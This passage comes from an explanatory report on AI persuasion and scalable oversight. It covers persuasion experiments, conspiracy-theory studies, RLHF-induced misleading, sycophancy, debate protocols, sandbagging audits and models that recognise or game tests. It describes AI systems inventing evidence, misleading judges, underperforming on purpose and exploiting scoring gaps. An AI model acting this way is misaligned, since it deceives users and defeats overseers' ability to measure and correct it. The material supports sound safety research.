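| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
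| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Of these, 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. By that measure, the AI had led by 6.0 points before coaching, so its lead shrank somewhat.

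In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of this advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups of people and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

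The AI's skill goes beyond typing quickly. Even at human speed, it matched some of the best debaters in the world on topics they had chosen and spent about 16 hours preparing. A program that merely produced a lot of text could not have done that, because it required finding relevant facts and responding to what the other person said. The tie is therefore better evidence of skill in argument than the lead, which mainly shows speed, a real ability but one that a judge can measure more directly with a clock.

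The experiments also suited the AI in some ways. Debaters train to speak to an audience, but here they had to type to a stranger. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer. A friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive than any of the people in the table.

Persuasiveness is also a poor guide to a system's other abilities. In the 2025 experiments, choosing the most promising of many replies made a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), though Hackenburg and colleagues believed both were considerably larger. Someone whose opinion changes by nine points therefore can't tell from that alone whether they talked to a leading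 model or to a small one with a good method of choosing its replies.

Most of the effect wore off. The 2026 group contacted people from the first three experiments again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later and found no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

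### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Testing what persuasion shows about truth requires questions with known answers and a persuader who argues for wrong answers as well as right ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. People took a quiz with two possible answers to each question and were paid for correct ones. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding.

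The last column, calculated from the results, shows how strongly someone's agreement indicated that an answer was right. It is the rate at which people chose an answer when it was right, divided by the rate at which they chose it when it was wrong.

| Who argued for the answer | Chosen when right | Chosen when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
| A person | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.1 |
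| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.8 |

Agreement with Claude was weaker evidence than an answer people had reached alone, but disagreement was stronger evidence. People rejected 55.1% of Claude's wrong answers and only 17.6% of its right ones, a ratio of 3.1. This makes sense because someone who resists a good persuader probably has a reason.

A ratio of 1.8 is still well above 1, so agreeing with Claude had some value. This must be partly because people already knew some of the answers. The ratio would probably be lower for a question the judge knows nothing about.

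People also became more careful as the quiz went on. If someone remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Experiences like this didn't make people noticeably more suspicious of human persuaders. But people have to know the right answer to catch the AI arguing for a wrong one, so a judge who consults an AI only on subjects they don't know much about seldom gets this warning.

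Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was persuasive partly because it used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally". The larger 2026 experiments do not support this as a general explanation, because the AI models in them used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

People may not care much about a quiz answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against it. According to an automated fact-check, about 91% of the theories were false and 2% were true.

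The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. People also rated the arguments for the theories as somewhat stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 against 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 5). The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

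One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and their confidence fell to 10%. On average, corrections left people less inclined to believe the theory than they had been at the start, so a person's certainty after the first conversation was a poor guide to what they would think after hearing the other side.

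Some of the persuasion didn't depend on false statements. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 4.6 points, although arguing against one lowered it by 11.0. In all three GPT-4o experiments, when the AI argued for a theory, belief rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The AI could mention suspicious facts and leave out the ordinary explanation, as the builder's AI did with its satisfied customers, and checking each statement would not have exposed the omission.

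An AI can also change minds when hardly any facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. Conversations with an AI still reduced people's belief in their conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else, and by nearly 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. The AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories, and more on urging caution and asking questions. Caution was reasonable, since nobody had good evidence for a plot. But the AI didn't know what had really happened, so such knowledge cannot explain why people changed their minds.

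### More facts, fewer of them right

The 2025 political experiments tested whether people resist an AI that gets its facts wrong, using 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with another AI whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% were more accurate than not.

The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It made the models 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. It also made them less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would make about 22 claims in a conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about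 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. Telling one large model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The better evidence is that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model asked for many facts runs out of accurate ones and continues making claims.

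In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, listeners were barely more likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as closely as true ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

### Training on human approval

The AIs in these experiments were told to persuade, but a model might also learn to mislead people through ordinary training, without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that this program rates highly. If the raters sometimes mistake a plausible answer for a correct one, the model can improve its ratings by making its answers more plausible.

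Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported the first evidence that this happens with human judges under what they considered a standard training method. Their model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but on questions it got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. The judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

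The researchers found the same pattern on programming problems, where judges had ten minutes and could run the code. The judges accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before it was trained and 47.9% after. The trained model's programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tended to try. One passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the first test a judge tried.

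These results are open to doubt. The models had only 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and judges with an hour instead of a few minutes would probably have caught more mistakes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more basic objection. They examined the code and concluded that serious bugs may explain much of the effect, by making the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, Wen defends the set-up as realistic.

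The 65.1% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what ordinary training does. But Chandna and colleagues still accept the idea behind the experiment, that training on human approval rewards AI models for misleading people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems.

Evidence from other models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after training on feedback. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test based on a marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, more unverified claims and more true statements that gave a false impression.

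The political experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues believed the versions were the same size and differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after they had learned from text. The newer version changed opinions by 3.5 points more, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI does not publish enough about this training to show whether human approval ratings caused these differences.

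### Votes and flattery

Developers also use human approval to compare models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes, and companies use the ranking in their advertising. Wen and colleagues object that the voters are anonymous, have no training and may spend only a minute on each decision. When they trained their reading model to score highly with a program trained on these votes, judges accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The critics' doubts about the training apply here too.

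Even careful voters can rank the less accurate of two models higher. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B answers 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on 24% of questions, only B is right on 14%, and both are right or both are wrong on the remaining 62%. Suppose also that voters always recognise and vote for the correct answer when only one model gives it, and otherwise vote for the answer they enjoy reading more, which is B's 60% of the time. B then gets 14% of the votes by being the only correct model and about 37% for its style, a total of about 51%.

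B's victory is the right result if the ranking is meant to show which answers people like. Such a ranking may be useful to someone who wants to write a pleasant letter. It misleads only people who read it as a ranking of ability. A judge can learn more from such votes by looking separately at questions whose answers voters could check, such as requests for code that they then ran.

Users' approval can distort a model's behaviour as well as its ranking. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and praised their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company later said it had relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that something was slightly wrong with the model, but a trial with a small number of users had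 gone well, and the company gave more weight to the favourable results.

Flattery is a form of persuasion that users can easily mistake for an independent opinion. If a model praises nearly every business plan, it is almost as likely to praise a bad plan as a good one. A user can check for this by submitting a plan that is known to have failed, or by presenting their own plan as a rival's and asking what is wrong with it. If the model praises the failed plan just as highly, its praise for the user's plan is little evidence that the plan is good.

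### When conviction does carry weight

One reply is that good arguments also persuade people, and there should be more of them for true claims than for false ones. An honest advocate can use any relevant fact, while someone defending a falsehood has to invent facts or leave some out. If people respond to good arguments even some of the time, they should be easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones.

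The experiments support this to some extent. In the conspiracy study with the unguarded GPT-4o, the AI changed beliefs by about the same amount on average whether it argued for or against a theory. But belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people when the AI argued against a theory, which was nearly always the true side, and in only 7% when it argued for one. Truth may not explain this difference, because people may find it easier to give up a theory than to adopt one.

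The models were also better at talking people out of publicly supporting a conspiracy theory than into it. In a later experiment with four newer models, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people prepared to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised it by less than 9 points with every model, and these increases could have been due to chance. People who ask themselves whether they would state a belief publicly may therefore be more careful than people who only rate their confidence in it. But being wrong about a conspiracy theory is embarrassing, so this may not help with a falsehood that sounds respectable.

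The strength of the evidence also depends on which system is doing the persuading. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always argued for a conspiracy theory when told to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. In that setting, a person persuaded by GPT-5.2 had better evidence that the claim was true than a person persuaded by Grok 4, even if the arguments felt equally strong, because GPT-5.2 would probably have refused to defend a falsehood. The judge would need to know this from tests of the model, since a system can easily claim that it never argues for anything false.

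A judge's conviction is the strongest evidence that an AI's claim is true when the judge has checked the argument, for instance by multiplying two claimed factors or following every line of a short proof. A false claim would have failed at some step. If the judge only agrees that a proof sounds right, that isn't strong evidence, because a false proof can sound right too.

Few judges can check every claim in a conversation as it happens. In the 2026 political experiments, the AI made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. A more practical method is to pause, list the claims the conclusion depends on, and look up a few at random. If 30% of the claims are false, checking five gives an 83% chance of finding at least one false one. These checks don't detect a misleading choice of true facts, so the judge also has to look for opposing evidence without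 letting the AI choose it.

A judge who expects to rely on an AI often can measure how strongly being persuaded by it indicates that a claim is true. A colleague prepares 40 claims in the same field, half of them true, and has the AI argue for each one. Suppose the judge accepts 16 of the 20 true claims and 4 of the 20 false ones. The judge is then about four times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, and this likelihood ratio of 4 makes their agreement useful evidence. If the judge accepts 18 true claims and 15 false ones, the ratio is only 1.2, which is too low to treat a convincing argument from this AI as a reason to believe its conclusion.

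The AI must argue as hard for the false claims as for the true ones, or the test will make the judge look more discerning than they are. The colleague also has to know the answers, so the claims must come from settled questions. The city could test its staff on old flood defences whose results are known, but the staff might be easier to mislead about a plan for the next 40 years.

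## Hearing two AIs argue opposite sides

The city could also give its AI adviser an opponent, a second AI that has read the same flood studies and argues for keeping the district. The second AI would gain by pointing out whatever the first had left out. The staff would still know less about flooding than either AI, but they would have help finding the omissions.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a less capable judge decides which said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The developer has the system play both sides and trains it on the verdicts.

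### From a holiday to a passport

In one example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, which the judge can check with the passport office. A full comparison would also cover beaches, prices and the weather in February, but the debaters skip these because each follows the line of argument most likely to win. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would have conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

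Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 1,024 and Alice says 173, when the right answer is 172. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice divides that half again, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
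| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 897 to 1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| … | … | … |
| 1,003 only | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice has to claim that 1,003 is prime. The judge, who has so far only added pairs of numbers, divides 1,003 by 17, gets 59, and rules against her. If she had said 172 and kept answering truthfully, Bob would have found no false count to attack. If the limit were 100 digits long, no computer could count the primes, but the debate would still reach a single number after about 330 halvings.

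### The theorem and the bet

Irving and colleagues show that a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE this way, the same class that Shamir's interactive proofs cover. The verifier in an interactive proof catches a liar by asking random questions, whereas in a debate the opponent chooses which part of the argument the judge checks. The theorem assumes that both debaters always make the best possible statement, which could take far more computing power than anyone has. It also assumes that the judge applies a precise rule without mistakes.

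Human judges have no such rule, so the proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One reason to believe this is that a liar has to make each statement fit all the others, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues imagine two people debating whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. One truthfully points out the cat's green eye. The other says the green patch is a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green above or below it.

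The bet could fail if a lie takes one sentence to state and an hour to refute, or if the judge already believes the lie. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle this. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

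### First trials with people

Early experiments found no benefit to human judges from reading opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. They were more accurate when they saw passages the writers had picked out, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

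*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added rebuttals, because the writers in the earlier experiment had not responded to each other. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the passages. The difference was not statistically significant. In both experiments the judges could skim the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less.

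*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) removed that option. Judges saw only short quotations from the story, which the software had verified, and could continue the debate for as many rounds as they wanted, though longer debates slightly lowered their score. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is not a reliable difference. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence and even worse at lying, so a judge who questioned it alone could often tell when it was arguing for the wrong answer. Human advisers who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

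Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning one adviser and 60% without help. AI judges also did best with debate, at 76%, compared with 54% after questioning one adviser and 48% without help.

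### Two persuaders instead of one

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, for instance by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and send the most convincing. AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive.

This fits the evidence that being persuaded by a single AI shows little about whether it is right. As Khan and colleagues' lone advisers became more persuasive, they improved more at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in one-sided conversations, AIs were equally good at persuading people who were unsure of an answer to accept a true one or a false one.

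In a debate, a more skilled liar also faces a more skilled opponent. The judge's accuracy need not change if both improve equally, and it rises if the truthful debater improves more. Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and that this advantage grew as the models became more persuasive overall. A likely reason is that the truthful debater had more of the story to quote, and the liar could not pass off invented quotations as genuine. The result might differ where the truth sounds odd and the falsehood is widely believed.

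Much of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both cases, even without rebuttals. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge answered 65.7% of hard questions correctly after a debate and 56.7% after hearing one adviser. It scored 62.0% after hearing two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. On easy questions, it did about as well with two advisers (82.2%) as with a debate (82.5%).

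### When the judge has the same information

Debaters who can read a story that the judge cannot see are obviously useful to the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the debaters are simply more capable than the judge. It used AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a lone adviser on all of them, but that adviser was wrong half the time, so the comparison with a judge answering without help is more informative. In that comparison, debate gave a clear advantage only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Elsewhere the advantage was small or absent.

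Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. When it argued alone, it was equally convincing to judges whether its answer was right or wrong. When another AI argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a harder subject than the plot of an obscure science-fiction story because people have strong feelings about it. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while conversations with a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. When a single adviser argued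 against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge gave it up about half the time. Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and 5 with a single adviser, so there is only weak evidence that they in particular need a second AI to argue the other side.

The latest experiment with human judges also had the most participants. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a lone adviser left it at about 50%.

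This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because judges who started at 41.3% would have reached about 50% by guessing between the two answers. The group with a lone adviser started at 51%, so guessing would not have improved its score. The final score of 57.6% is also not far above chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not help.

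These studies suggest that a debate is usually better than a single adviser for a person who lacks the facts. They provide less evidence about long chains of reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard only because the subjects were unfamiliar.

### As the debaters pull ahead

People have too little time to judge every debate that a developer might use in training, so AIs would have to judge many of them. Carro and colleagues found AI judges unpredictable. Compared with judging without debate, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

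*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system. They compared debate with three other contests, such as finding a back door hidden in code. Debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given gap, but in all four contests the rate fell as the stronger system improved. A procedure that works with today's debaters could therefore fail with later ones unless the judges improve too.

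Letting a weaker judge read more of the debate can make up for some of its weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models on an AI judge's verdicts. They got nearly the same accuracy with a deliberately weakened judge that also read a rebuttal as with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob always knows which half contains the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can prevent this by breaking an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent cannot tell which one is false, even if both debaters know that something is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such arguments had appeared in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

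Suppose Alice claims that a 250-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong. But to identify the false claim he would have to find a factor, which could take thousands of years of computing. If the rules make him challenge one claim, he will probably pick a true one and lose. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but most questions have no such shortcut.

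In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate, Bob gives each of Alice's statements a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of his figures and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that statement. Bob could give each of the 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no factor. Alice cannot find the factor either, so she cannot reliably pick a figure that is wrong. Her case fails because the 1% chances add up across the 100 ranges, making it quite possible that one of them contains a factor.

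They prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using computing power comparable to hers. But some true arguments also fail. Even if the number really were prime, the same 100 statements with the same small doubts would not be enough to show it. An honest Alice needs what they call a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly. For example, a programmer might use many overlapping tests to support a claim that some code works, so that doubt about any one test matters little.

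The proof that an honest Alice can win assumes that she can find a stable argument, that its parts are simple enough to solve, and that the human correctly answers the small questions at the end. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the first version of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The theorem does not show how often real questions have stable arguments, and a question such as whether to abandon a district may have none.

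### Shared mistakes and capital letters

An AI cannot expose its opponent's error if it makes the same error itself. If both of the city's AIs learned from the same outdated map, they may argue about pumps and walls without mentioning that the river has moved. Two copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence, just as a disciple's agreement adds little to the testimony of Goldman's expert. Using models from different developers, or giving each AI different sources, should help. The staff can also list the assumptions that both sides accept and check a few of them.

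Most of the experiments could not measure this danger, because the researchers assigned one debater to defend the right answer. In real use, both debaters may be wrong. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well people choose when one debater is right, which is easier than noticing that both are wrong.

Judges also make mistakes when the honest debater has said enough. In 38% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had played on a mistaken intuition. Rhetoric and style had swayed the judge in only 8%, but those debaters were people who hadn't been trained to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The AI debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against their opponents when they had a chance to reply.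 Removing the formatting before the judge reads the debate would still leave the accusations.

### When to withhold a verdict

If a debate comes down to a point the judge can check, such as a quotation, a sum or the price of a pump, the judge should check it and then decide. If it ends with the two AIs disagreeing about storms in 2060, the judge has learned where they disagree but has no good reason to pick a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits that a question is too hard and can defend that view against the opponent. If no defence were required, a debater could avoid any difficult question by saying it is too hard.

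Judges who abstain when unsure give fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. When Parrish and colleagues gave judges who had read the rebuttals a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3% and right ones from 72.2% to 64.7%. Judges can also make the avoidable mistake of ending a debate too soon. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides. Waiting for one more round would give the other debater a chance to reply.

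Judges also need to learn how far to trust their own confidence. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. Confident judges were right more often, but not as often as they expected. The city's staff could check their own confidence by judging 50 practice debates about old flood defences whose results are known. If they say they are 90% sure in 20 of these and are right in 15, they should treat 90% confidence as roughly 75%. Both AIs should defend wrong answers in some of the practice debates. If the staff confidently pick a winner in those too, they have not learned to notice when the right answer is missing.

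## Judging honesty and hidden ability

Practice debates show the city's staff how good their judgement is, but not whether the AIs were doing their best or saying what they believed. An AI might know of a cheaper sea wall and never mention it, because nobody asked in a way that brought it up or it had a reason to keep quiet.

### What a failure leaves open

Success on a fair test, such as designing a working pump controller without help, sets a lower bound on a system's ability, but failure doesn't set an upper one. A system that fails may have had a confusing prompt, lacked a tool it needed, or been able to do the task but not inclined to.

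A success is fair evidence of ability only if it did not come from luck or cheating. Suppose a judge asks ten yes-or-no questions under 20 different prompts and keeps the best score. A system that guesses has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right under any one prompt, but about a two-in-three chance of doing so under at least one of the 20. The judge should therefore choose the best prompt using one set of questions and report that prompt's score on another set.

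Some models cheat far more often than others. The company Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a model cheats in most such scenarios, a high score is weak evidence of its ability until someone checks how the model got it.

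To raise the lower bound, testers use elicitation: giving a system the prompts, tools and time that bring out its best performance. They may also have to remove obstacles that the developer added. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* explains that the company tested the model's hacking ability without its usual safeguards, because these would have hidden what it could do. xAI separately measured how often the model refused harmful requests with the safeguards on. Someone who saw only the refusals might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

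If several different improvements to the elicitation in a row make no difference, the system is probably near its limit. The strength of that conclusion depends on how good the elicitation is. Suppose a judge starts with a 50% chance that a system has some ability, and that systems without it always fail. If simple prompting would bring out the ability in 60% of the systems that have it, a failure lowers the chance from 50% to about 29%. If a more thorough effort would bring it out in 95%, a failure lowers the chance to about 5% instead. The chance never reaches zero, and the judge can learn how well a method works only by trying it on systems whose hidden abilities someone already knows.

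### Finding deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran such a trial, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The trial studied "sandbagging", in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. A developer might release such a model with too few safeguards because it looked harmless. Testers have already seen GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, occasionally underperform on purpose.

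One team prepared five models. It trained two, Cedar and Oak, to do worse than they could on certain tests, and kept a way to unlock their full performance to prove they had the ability. The other three were honest. Some of the models also had harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives, which might make an honest model look suspicious. A second team had to find the underperformers without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them.

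The second team first spent up to 160 hours of work reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was hiding something.

| Model | What it was doing | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
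| Cedar | Underperforming on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforming on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Its best | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Its best | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Its best | 95% | 95% |

The team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after training. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. In the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model safe to release, but Cedar's deliberate mistakes looked just like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. Yew was a weak model, but the first team had padded it to look larger, which probably made its failures seem deliberate.

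Training was much better than prompting at bringing out hidden ability. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both underperforming models on that test. Training on examples from tasks where a model was not underperforming did not restore its performance. The second team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles, and Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed Oak.

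The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less to a judge who only wants to know what the model can do, because the higher score is a new lower bound on its ability whether it had been hiding that ability or just needed an example.

It might be harder to bring out the hidden ability of a model that underperforms for its own reasons than that of a model trained to underperform. Both underperforming models were also versions of the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The second team would have had no correct example to train on for work such as planning a city's flood defences.

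### Behaving differently in a test

A model's behaviour may change when it recognises a test, even if it has no plan to underperform. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models get better at recognising tests with each generation. They notice inconsistent replies from software tools, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response, so a test that was realistic for one model may look artificial to the next. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

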